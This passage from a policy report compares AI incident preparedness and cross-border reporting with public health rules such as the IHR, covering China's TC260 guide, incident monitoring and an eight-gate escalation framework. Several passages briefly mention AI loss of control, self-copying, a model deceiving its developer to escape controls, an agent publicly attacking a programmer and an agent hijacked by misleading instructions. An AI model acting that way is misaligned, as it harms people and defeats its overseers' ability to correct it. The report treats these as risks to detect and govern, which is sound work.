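| Phase | TC260 guide | Measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Response team, plans for each type and level of incident, training and drills | Thresholds of dangerous capability with a safeguard ready for each; direct channels between developers and officials |
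| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring strategy, data analysis, automatic alerts | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; checks for suspicious queries and for models copying themselves |
| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, restore and test the service | Restrict or suspend a dangerous model, for the public and inside the company |
| Review | Regular evaluations, simulation exercises, a record of lessons | Investigations that do not assign blame; exercises based on past incidents and near misses |

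The guide resembles a manual for running a secure website. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) traces the guide's incident categories and preparation measures to older national standards for information security, and the recommended technical measures include keyword libraries. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool for controlling content. A company could follow every step, respond quickly when its chatbot produced banned material, and still not know whether its next model could help someone build a weapon.

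### Adding catastrophic risks to China's rules

Zhang and colleagues want to fill this gap with frontier safety policies, documents in which a developer commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Leading Western developers already have such policies, and their thresholds work much like the tripwires in the Venice statement.

Zhang and colleagues would add the new duty to a procedure that Chinese companies already follow. Before offering a generative AI service to the public, a provider must register it with regulators and pass a security assessment. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out the details. The provider must keep documents on its training data, how workers labelled it and how the provider plans to monitor the service. The model must pass tests for 31 security risks, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness and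 individual rights. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would have to name several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company would have a plan before its models reached them. Regulators could adopt tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

TC260 has considered these dangers before. In a draft of the standard from February 2024, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

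Using the existing registration is the most practical part of the proposal, because regulators would need no new institution and could refuse approval to companies that did not comply. Voluntary promises have a poor record. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three Chinese companies that promised to publish safety frameworks at the 2024 Seoul AI summit had done so, and that eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had broken the promise. But a rule may not be enough either. In the introduction to its translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the US research centre CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

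The proposal also concentrates on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledge that safety policies do little for response and recovery. They also concede that thresholds work best for foreseen, measurable dangers. Even a perfect policy would leave officials without instructions for a foreign model, or one that someone had downloaded and altered at home.

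China's handling of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, gives some idea of how its authorities respond to AI problems. Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted the agent rapidly in early 2026. In February, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry warned that misleading instructions or a malicious takeover could make it act without authorisation. In March, the national computer emergency team added that it might misunderstand users and delete important emails or data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it in real time and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. The response took weeks and involved at least three bodies. It was adequate for a faulty product and shows that Chinese officials can recognise an AI problem and act on it before a disaster, but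 it is less reassuring about their ability to handle an attack that unfolds within hours.

### Untested plans and missing powers

China's guide and the American study both call for drills, but that does not mean anyone has held one. The question came up on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and law, held that year in London. In a closed session on serious incidents, 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of AI companies and national safety institutes, discussed what governments and industry would need. The Future Society, the think tank that organised the session, summarised the discussion in *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

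Participants thought that many organisations had response plans which existed only on paper. Staff had never trained on them, or had trained so long ago that they had forgotten the steps. Some plans had gone out of date as AI capabilities advanced. Organisations had not worked out which other teams and companies they would depend on, or tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, emergency exercises are compulsory and routine.

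The Future Society offers these points as informed opinion, not survey findings. It says the ideas gathered notable support, without claiming consensus, and gives no count of plans or drills. But the diagnosis is plausible and fits the failed Ebola tests in Bunia. A drill that used samples of an unfamiliar strain could have exposed the weakness in advance. An AI drill might expose equally mundane problems, such as an emergency contact who has left the company.

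The group wanted governments to require major developers and deployers to show, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to an incident. Regulators would run tabletop exercises, in which the people responsible talk through a simulated crisis, and governments would hold emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them. Some participants objected that rules based on harms that have not yet happened are speculative, burdensome and easy to attack as overreach. Exercises are probably the easiest of these measures to defend, since a day of simulation costs little and does not require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

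The experts also described a mismatch between expertise and power. AI safety institutes understand advanced models but depend on companies' voluntary cooperation to test them, and participants feared that enforcement powers would damage that cooperation. Regulators can compel companies to hand over information but often cannot interpret it. The Future Society suggests keeping the roles separate and building formal channels between them. In an emergency, an institute's engineers could then tell a regulator within the hour which records to demand. Even so, investigators may struggle to find out where else a dangerous system is running, because companies often lack adequate records of the systems they have deployed or how they modified them.

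### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

Drills prepare people for a sudden crisis, but officials must also notice when a familiar kind of harm is getting worse. Counting incidents, the obvious method, can badly mislead them. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why and try to solve the problem with methods epidemiologists use when case counts are incomplete.

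The number of reports depends on three things: how widely people use a system, how often it causes harm at a given level of use, and how many of the harmful events anyone reports. Roughly,

reports = users × harm rate × share of cases reported.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. In its second year, it gains many users, its developer halves the rate of harm, and a widely publicised court case makes journalists far more likely to report new cases.

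| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 40 million |
| People harmed per million users | 10 | 5 |
| People harmed | 100 | 200 |
| Share of cases reported | 10% | 30% |
| Reports | 10 | 60 |

Reports have risen sixfold, while the number of people harmed has doubled and the risk to each user has halved. An analyst who divided reports by users would get 1 per million in the first year and 1.5 in the second, and would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become 50% more dangerous. The analyst would also need to know the share of cases reported to see that it had become safer. A hospital manager would care most about the number of people harmed, because twice as many need treatment.

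Abraham and colleagues correct incident counts in three ways. They estimate how many incidents have happened but not yet reached a database, a technique epidemiologists call nowcasting. They divide the result by a measure of how widely people use the technology. Finally, they adjust for media attention, for example with Google search data.

They then sort each type of harm into one of six phases: no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, persistent and uncontrolled, persistent but controlled, and rare and controlled. Governments also classified the COVID-19 epidemic by phase when they could not trust the exact case numbers. Officials might only monitor a rare harm but order audits for one that was spreading fast.

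### How well the corrections worked

Abraham and colleagues checked the method on accidents with self-driving cars because better data existed for them. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days, as well as the number of miles their cars drive. The researchers compared these records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press reports.

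The two sources barely agreed. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together, and allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. When the researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Even with statistical corrections, press reports were therefore almost useless for identifying the phase that the official records indicated. They also reached the database an average of 170 days after the event. Some very long delays account for much of that average, and the researchers' delay model implies that about half the reports arrived within roughly 17 days, but that would still be too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours.

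The number of incidents in the database stayed about level between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles, calculated from the mileage figures, appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incident numbers to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. However, the fall in the rate was not statistically significant, so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

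They conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. As a demonstration, they set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and read the remaining incident reports for signs that companies were starting or stopping services in California. They identified Waymo's early tests in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Their method is reasonable, but it does not show that an expert panel would get the answer right. The researchers interpreted the reports themselves, the events were well known, and they acknowledge that they found changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each one was. A fairer test would give the database to specialists who had not seen the official records, then compare their answers with those records.

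The use of deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, was harder still to measure, because nobody records how many are made. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After the corrections, the 296 deepfake incidents in the database showed a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held when they varied their assumptions, which suggests that the correction can give an earlier warning than the raw count. But popularity among programmers is a rough measure of use, and a poor one for fraudsters who rent a finished service.

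The labels need similar caution. The researchers placed deepfakes in the persistent and uncontrolled phase, although their own six-phase rules gave "persistent but controlled". They chose the more serious label because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk structurally. The rules also compare each month with the long-run average for the same type of harm, so the labels cannot be used to judge whether deepfakes are more dangerous than self-driving cars.

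The comparison does show why an authority must be able to reach whoever controls a system. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its tests immediately. As Abraham and colleagues put it, "When a regulator called, someone answered." By contrast, thousands of people had copied the deepfake programs before any regulator took an interest, and no company could recall them. A significant drop in the corrected risk followed a rule that TikTok introduced in August 2020, while later international declarations and laws had no such effect. Other events may have contributed to the drop, but a government can at least find and instruct platforms.

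This work borrows its methods from epidemiology and its function from disease surveillance, but it takes no rules from the IHR. It suits harms that build up over months, whereas in an attack that lasts a day, officials need the hotline and the trained person answering it.

### AI codes in health records

The Athens participants proposed a simpler link with public health, in which health services would add standard codes for AI to the reporting systems they already use. A doctor who treated a patient for an overdose could record that a chatbot had recommended the dose. Health officials could then count such cases across the country instead of depending on a relative to contact a journalist. The Future Society expects this to need only modest changes, because health data already follow common definitions.

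In the medical chatbot example, codes would lead doctors to report a larger and, more importantly, steadier share of cases, since they would record them whether or not chatbots were in the news. Officials would still need to get the number of users from the developer. Doctors would have to ask patients about AI and judge whether it had contributed, which is often difficult, as Gomez and colleagues found with psychological harm. The codes would also make the health system part of AI monitoring, rather than just a model for it, so countries with weak disease surveillance would have weak AI surveillance too. They would capture only harms that people see a doctor about, so a stolen model would not appear in the figures until someone had used it to hurt people.

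## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported abroad

A national authority that detects an AI incident has to decide whether other countries need to know. Hospitals in the next country get no warning if it reports too little, but the few urgent warnings get lost among thousands of routine ones if it reports everything. For disease, countries make this decision using a one-page flowchart in the IHR. The most developed equivalent for AI is the framework by Gomez and colleagues, which copies one part of that flowchart closely and takes much of the rest from finance and aviation.

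### The IHR test

The flowchart, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, is Annex 2 of the IHR. The four diseases on its always-notify list are smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. These need no further assessment, because even one case is unusual and may have a serious impact on public health.

For any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

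1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two or more of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A new infection that causes only mild illness therefore qualifies if it is likely to spread abroad. Officials must always work through the questions for a further list of diseases, which includes Ebola.

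Officials do not need to know the cause before they report. When four health workers in Mongbwalu died within four days in spring 2026, the event was serious and unexpected, so it met the test well before the laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus. Under the guidance for officials, the answer to the fourth question is also yes if foreign officials or international media have already asked for more information.

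Because the test is so broad, it is applied inconsistently. *Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George, 2021) reviews several studies of how well it works. In one, national focal points applied the test to fictional events, and researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Median agreement was 81% for events that required a report but only 55% for those that did not, which means that many officials would have reported events unnecessarily. In another study, an investigator using the test missed a small number of events that experts would have reported. A WHO consultation found that some states were unsure whether they had to wait for a laboratory result before reporting.

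Too many reports are better than too few in a warning system, at least while somebody has time to read them. But these officials had a defined job and a test that had been in use for several years. People applying an AI version of the test would start with less experience and vaguer terms, and would probably disagree more.

### Eight gates and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the emergency rules of other industries. They kept the eight that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and seemed workable with the limited information available early in an incident. Each incident goes through these criteria in order until one determines whether to escalate it to international coordination, alert other countries or discard it.

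At the first gate, an assessor records whether AI contributed to the incident and their confidence in that judgement. They exclude the incident only if they are reasonably sure that AI played no part. If the evidence is thin or disputed, the incident remains under consideration while investigators look for more. Gomez and colleagues took this tolerance of uncertainty partly from the IHR, under which a state reports an event "associated with" a disease without proving the connection.

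At the second gate, an assessor must state openly if a rule outside the framework excludes the incident. The framework itself excludes nothing, but other rules do. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not cover military systems.

The third gate copies the always-notify list, with immediate escalation for help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights and loss of control, each defined narrowly. A model must have given expert-level help with such a weapon. A theft counts only if the model could seriously increase the risk of misuse and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. Loss of control means that the developer cannot confirm it can correct or shut down its system.

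In all three cases, there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects.

At the fourth gate, the assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. If one occurred recently enough, the assessor adds the harms together and judges them as one event. The time limit is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a shared model or dataset; about 60 days for a contextual cause, such as the way companion apps keep people talking; and about 90 days for a capability, such as a tendency to flatter users that appears in several companies' chatbots.

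This rule comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs computer failures at financial firms. Every month, a bank must check whether small failures within a six-month period that have the same apparent cause together amount to a major incident. The IHR have no such rule and normally deal with single events, although an outbreak is itself a collection of cases.

At the fifth gate, the assessor checks whether the harm fits one of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to democratic norms, and then rates its severity on a five-level scale. A rating of 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any one category leads to escalation.

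Less severe incidents go on to the sixth gate, which concerns spread. Confirmed harm in two or more countries leads to escalation. If harm is confirmed in only one country but is still spreading, the outcome depends on whether the harm can cross borders, whether stopping it requires action abroad and whether it is permanent. The seventh gate covers incidents that have stopped spreading but did lasting damage that affects other countries. For example, if an AI agent deleted the only copy of a shipping register, the incident would be over, but foreign ports would still lack the data.

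The last gate covers near misses, meaning events that would have reached level 4 or 5. These lead to an alert if the same fault could affect other developers or countries. Banking and aviation offer precedents. Bank supervisors expect firms to study losses they narrowly avoided. Aviation investigators examine serious incidents as well as crashes, and they do not assign blame, which strongly affects whether people report near misses.

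### How much of Annex 2 remains

Only two of the four questions in Annex 2, those on seriousness and international spread, have direct counterparts among the gates. The question on travel and trade restrictions has none. Gomez and colleagues left out novelty as a separate criterion because they thought the gates for patterns and near misses covered the important part of it. Like the IHR, the gates leave out intent, since other countries need a warning whether an event is an attack or an accident, and early on nobody may know which it is.

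The bigger change is how the answers combine. Under Annex 2, an event needs two positive answers, so spread alone is not enough. In the AI framework, a single gate can decide the outcome, which causes a problem at the sixth gate. If a chatbot's bad recipe gave one user in France and one in Japan a stomach ache, the detailed rules would require escalation because the harm, though minor, occurred in two countries. Under a shorter description of the framework, incidents that cross borders without being severe would trigger only an alert, which is more sensible.

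Nuclear accidents have a similar rule that works better. A convention adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster requires a country to give notice of an accident whose radiation could cross its border, however severe the country itself rates it. That rule seldom applies because radiation seldom crosses a border, whereas AI services do so on the day they launch. Assessors who followed the sixth gate literally would flood the receiving body with trivial reports, so an AI version of the rule would need at least a minimum level of harm.

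### Ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues took ten incidents through the gates and noted where each left the series and what evidence had been available. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the outcome changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response.

| Incident | What decided the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
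| State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help | Severity | Escalate |
| Mass production of non-consensual deepfakes with Grok | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Near miss | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Deaths and harm across borders | Escalate |
| AI agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Near miss | Alert |
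| Alleged ricin plot in India | No confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Military exclusion | Discard |
| Missed warning before a school shooting in Canada | AI not among the causes | Discard |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Severity of the grouped incidents | Escalate |
| Poisoning of AI training data by a linked network | Severity | Escalate |

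The framework worked best for sudden events in which AI had a visible role. In the espionage case, a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding agent against critical infrastructure in several countries, and Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Even then, the company that investigated the misuse and published the findings had also built the model, and outsiders could not check its main claims.

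The Moltbook case is a good argument for the near-miss gate. Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let a program act through somebody's account. Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of hearing about it, so none of the earlier gates would have caught it.

The Russian campaign was harder because most of its incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, journalists and the media auditor NewsGuard uncovered the links between the incidents. The time limits at the fourth gate would also have separated the incidents, since investigators connected some of them months or years later, and the framework has no way to reopen a group when new evidence arrives.

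### Why the ricin plot dropped out

In November 2025, Indian authorities made arrests over an alleged plot to use ricin, a deadly poison. They seized precursor chemicals and found signs that somebody had scouted possible targets. The third gate is meant for events such as biological or chemical attacks, but Gomez and colleagues discarded this case at the first gate because nobody had publicly established that the accused, a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, had used AI for the plot. If investigators had confirmed that a model helped to produce the poison, the case would have led to immediate escalation.

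AI involvement in this case was unknown, not ruled out. Under the framework's own rules, an incident with low confidence about the cause should stay in the system while investigators look for evidence. It is reasonable to exclude plots that have nothing to do with AI, because police and intelligence services have other channels for warning one another about terrorists. Gomez and colleagues wonder whether the first gate needs a "hold for investigation" status for cases where AI involvement is unknown, and it clearly does.

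The evidence lacked any record of what the accused had asked a chatbot. Only the investigators and the company would have such a record, and neither was likely to send it to a foreign registry. An AI official who suspects that a chatbot helped a poisoner may need a court order to check, whereas a health official who suspects smallpox can send a sample to a laboratory.

The other two discarded cases raise different problems. By the researchers' estimate, the Israeli military systems involved the most severe harm of all ten incidents, although the Israeli military disputes the accounts of how it used them. That case dropped out because of a military exclusion, even though the framework is supposed to have none. In Canada, OpenAI had closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its threshold for a credible and imminent danger. The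 user later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treated the company's systems as a possible means of detection, not a cause, so the incident dropped out at the first gate. Yet they use the case to argue that developers should sometimes raise the alarm before harm occurs.

### How much the test proves

Ten cases is a small sample, and they are not all independent, because the poisoned training data was part of the Russian campaign. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk, and judged the results themselves. No outside panel had decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation, so the framework's results could not be checked against an independent answer. The studies of Annex 2, by contrast, compared officials' judgments with those of independent experts.

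Gomez and colleagues' own judgements also vary. They rate the combined harm of the Grok deepfakes at level 3 in their detailed record and at level 4 to 5 elsewhere. They describe the espionage case as immediate escalation in one place, but in the detailed record it passed the third gate and escalated on severity. Officials in different countries will probably disagree too, since even the people who designed the criteria reached two answers about the same case. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and recommend exercises with several groups of participants.

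The test also cannot show how many false alarms the framework would raise, because nearly all the cases were already notorious. A better trial would have officials from several countries separately judge about fifty written cases, most of them routine. For now, the ten incidents are most useful for finding weak points in the criteria and in existing laws.

### What current law requires

The EU and California require some AI companies to report incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail for developers of those models. California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's RAISE Act applies to large developers.

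| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
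| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of model weights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and otherwise much as above |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this greatly increases the risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to the police or another safety agency if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
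| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents at large developers | Office within the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest general one, and it equals the total time the IHR allow for assessment and notification. California's standard deadline is five times as long. The figures are only roughly comparable because the periods start at different moments, but none of these laws was designed to produce a warning within hours unless someone is about to be hurt.

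Gomez and colleagues found four faults in the design of such rules, looking mainly at the EU and California. One is that most triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a Californian developer whose weights have been stolen doesn't have to report the theft until it causes a death or injury, which the developer may never find out about. In the imagined hospital attack, the company has seen suspicious code but no injured patient, so it could lawfully choose not to report it. Only SB 53's trigger for models that deceive their developers doesn't require confirmed harm. The Code of Practice covers stolen weights better, but a company can decline to sign it.

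Both laws also treat incidents one at a time, so a hundred small failures with a shared cause do not count as one serious incident, even if the pattern would be obvious to someone who saw all the reports. DORA has required financial firms to group related incidents in this way, so the idea is workable, at least within one company. Doing the same across several AI companies would require a central body with access to all their incident data.

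Some thresholds are hard to apply in a hurry. To decide whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", an engineer would need to know what those obligations are, what breaches each one and whether the company's data shows signs of a breach. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a much clearer but very high threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to some of 10,000 users would fall far below it. DORA's thresholds are a useful compromise. They include more than 100,000 clients affected, a disruption of over 24 hours or effects in at least two EU countries, all of which a duty officer can check.

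The fourth fault is that the laws assume an incident has a beginning and an end. Gomez and colleagues' own framework has this fault as much as the laws do, and the deepfake case below shows where the difficulty starts.

### Whether the reports reach other countries

In the EU, a national authority that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk AI system must immediately notify the European Commission, through the arrangements member states use to alert one another to dangerous products. For general-purpose models, the AI Office acts for the whole EU from the start.

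No comparable duty exists outside the EU. California's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary, but the summary will be anonymous and come far too late to serve as a warning. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to inform a foreign government, and the EU AI Act does not require the EU to inform the US or India, though officials may still contact their foreign counterparts informally. Gomez and colleagues point out that arrangements that are at once mandatory, international and specific to AI are still undeveloped.

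China's emergency plan has the same gap, which is the largest difference from the IHR. The laws would still be a good foundation for an international reporting duty, because the reports would already exist and countries would only have to agree which ones the receiving authority must forward, and by when.

### One case, two tests

In January 2026, thousands of unconnected users of the social network X used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and post them publicly. The case is useful because most of the individual acts looked too small to warrant an international warning.

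Applying Annex 2 to the Grok incident means replacing "public health impact" with harm and "travel or trade restrictions" with restrictions on the service. An official looking at a handful of complaints might not have called the harm serious, and only Grok's developer, xAI, knew the full number of images. But the event was unusual because, although deepfakes had been common for years, a mass-market chatbot that made them on request and published them on a major social network was new. The risk of international spread was obvious, since X operates almost everywhere. The official would therefore have answered yes to two questions on the first day and had 24 hours to report.

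The other two answers would also soon have become yes. Counting the images would have shown that the harm was serious, and investigations in twelve jurisdictions made restrictions likely. Under the health guidance, inquiries from foreign officials would have been enough to answer yes to the question about restrictions.

The adapted test quickly gives the right result here. But the answer to the question about spread is yes for almost any AI product with users around the world, so in practice an incident needs only one more yes from the other three questions to reach the threshold of two. Any odd new fault in a popular chatbot would be reportable because it was unexpected. Health officials already report too much under Annex 2, and the problem would be worse for AI.

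Under the eight criteria, the case proceeds as follows:

1. AI was clearly a cause, with high confidence.
2. No exclusion applied.
3. There was no weapon, stolen model or loss of control, so immediate escalation did not apply.
4. The images had shared causes in what Grok could do and how X distributed the results, so the assessor treated them as one incident.
5. The harm fitted the categories for toxic content, rights and privacy, but reached only level 3 in each, even in aggregate.
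6. Authorities in at least twelve jurisdictions were investigating, so the case escalated because of harm in several countries.

The seventh gate would have led to the same result, because nobody can take back an image that strangers have already saved. The case could be decided without the eighth gate.

Both tests lead to a warning, but in the eight criteria severity contributes nothing to it. The severity scale defines level 4 by tangible losses and has no equivalent of a casualty count for humiliation or distress. An assessor also cannot combine level 3 harms across categories or give extra weight to harm done to children. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the severity gate is "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The case escalated through the overly broad rule at the sixth gate, which would also have escalated a far less serious case. The recipe example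 suggests adding a minimum severity to that rule. The scale would then need repair too, or cases like Grok might not escalate.

Current law would have been slower than either test. None of the triggers in SB 53 fits the case well. In the EU, the images could have counted as a breach of fundamental rights, but the deadline for reporting one is 15 days. At its peak rate, Grok could have produced about 2.4 million images in that time. Regulators acted sooner because the images were public, but they could not spot harms in private conversations this way.

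### Harms with no beginning

Some serious harms from AI never become an event that anyone could report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found a severe potential for the AI to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These are signs of risk and do not prove that a chatbot caused anyone's illness. But if chatbots do contribute, the harm continues every week in most countries, and officials have no specific day on which to start the 24-hour reporting clock.

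This objection is awkward for any system modelled on outbreak reporting. At the sixth gate, the answer for a permanent harm is always yes. If officials accept that answer, the alerts never stop and people learn to ignore them. If they decide that a permanent condition is not an incident, the harm goes unreported, even if it gets much worse.

Gomez and colleagues reply that officials should watch for an abnormal change in the harm. Banks lose money to fraud every day, but they escalate only when losses exceed the normal level by more than a set tolerance. For AI, companies would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's measure overlap but differ. They would then need to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as they do today. Only then could anyone set the tolerances. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an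 international response*, include non-consensual deepfakes among the harms that need an agreed baseline. Grok would have been an easy first case, since thousands of images an hour came from that one service.

The tolerance should cover the number of people who show signs of a crisis as well as the rate. For example, if a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and 0.07% of them show these signs, the baseline is 490,000 people. If the number of users doubles while the rate stays the same, that rises to 980,000 people, but a tolerance of 0.1% would trigger no alarm. A company that improved its detection would also appear to have a growing problem, while one that detected little would look safe. At present each developer in effect chooses its own baseline, and outsiders cannot check it.

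A baseline also doesn't show whether the existing level of harm is acceptable. That is a fair criticism, but acceptable harm is mostly a matter for ordinary product regulation. It is enough for an emergency system to detect when a familiar harm suddenly gets worse.

The IHR already do this for disease. Malaria kills people every day without a daily notification to WHO, but an unexpected surge can qualify because one of the questions in Annex 2 is whether an event is unusual. Patel and George suggest making that question more precise by checking whether the number of cases is large for the place, time and population, which is close to a tolerance. Gomez and colleagues took the idea of a tolerance from finance. They left out the question about unusual events, which is the only one in the health test that could have supplied the idea.

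## Getting states and companies to report

Even when laws and treaties define exactly what to report, states and companies often have good reasons to keep quiet. A warning about an outbreak or a dangerous AI system mostly helps others, while the party that gives it may be blamed, lose trade or face lawsuits. States have had this problem under the IHR for about two decades, and their record is the best available guide to how they might behave under an AI agreement.

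### Why silence can be rational

A public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, describe outbreak warnings as a global public good that depends on the self-interest of individual nations. They used game theory to study when countries report, but a much simpler calculation shows the main forces at work. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country R in lost trade and tourism, and brings it help worth A, such as vaccines. Concealing the outbreak costs it C, but only if others find out, which has probability p. A government that cares only about money will report if

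R − A < p × C.

If R is $100 million, A is $20 million and C is $200 million, the government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%. Tripling the help to $60 million lowers that threshold to 20%. Other countries can also make reporting more attractive by imposing fewer travel bans, punishing concealment or looking for outbreaks themselves.

The person deciding whether to report may be a local official with a job to protect. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists working in 19 countries and territories, and interviewed 16 of them. Half said staff shortages had a high impact on reporting, but 24 said the same of fear of punishment or blame, and 22 of pressure not to report. One interviewee had investigated cholera in a tourist town whose officials did not want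 to declare an outbreak. Another described a province that stopped a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from reaching the national government. Only 11 of the 56 thought punishing people who fail to report would help greatly, while 40 thought training would. The sample was small and the participants volunteered, so the exact figures matter less than how often fear came up.

### How states have behaved under the IHR

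The IHR rest on a bargain in which states report disease early and, in return, other states limit the restrictions they impose. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to the international health conferences that began in 1851. States have not reliably kept either side of it. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, under the 1969 version of the rules states often failed to report and routinely restricted trade and travel too much. When SARS broke out, China at first feared that disclosing it would harm its economy.

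The 2005 version did not end the delays. *The Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in West Africa* suggests that political sensitivity partly explains why countries reported the 2014 epidemic late. Talwar and colleagues note that local delays in reporting COVID-19 held up the global response by several weeks. *Concealing Disease*, a statistical analysis of outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, found evidence that states' unwillingness to report, as well as their inability, caused delays. Inability mattered in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, where Think Global Health describes gaps in capacity and gives no sign that the DRC hid anything. Better laboratories would have helped there, but they don't make a governor who fears losing tourists more willing to report.

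Countries that report promptly can face travel restrictions, as South Africa did over the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the variant in late 2021, and South Africa reported it openly. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) describes how other governments immediately restricted travel to and from South Africa and in some cases its neighbours, although the variant had already spread well beyond the region. The United Kingdom, the first to act, lifted its ban on 15 December, by which time Omicron was the dominant strain there, according to *Omicron*. The ban may have gained the UK some time, and Meier and colleagues accept that the IHR allow travel restrictions if scientific evidence supports them and no milder measure would do. But the ban harmed southern Africa and failed to keep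 the variant out.

The same thing happened in 2026. *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 15 countries had imposed travel restrictions eleven days after WHO declared the Ebola emergency. Some of the restrictions covered South Sudan, which had recorded no cases. Like Khabook, Jean Kaseya, who heads the African Union's health agency, warned in The Star's *Africa CDC chief slams Ebola-related travel bans* (2026) that such bans can discourage reporting. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the reports governments decided not to make.

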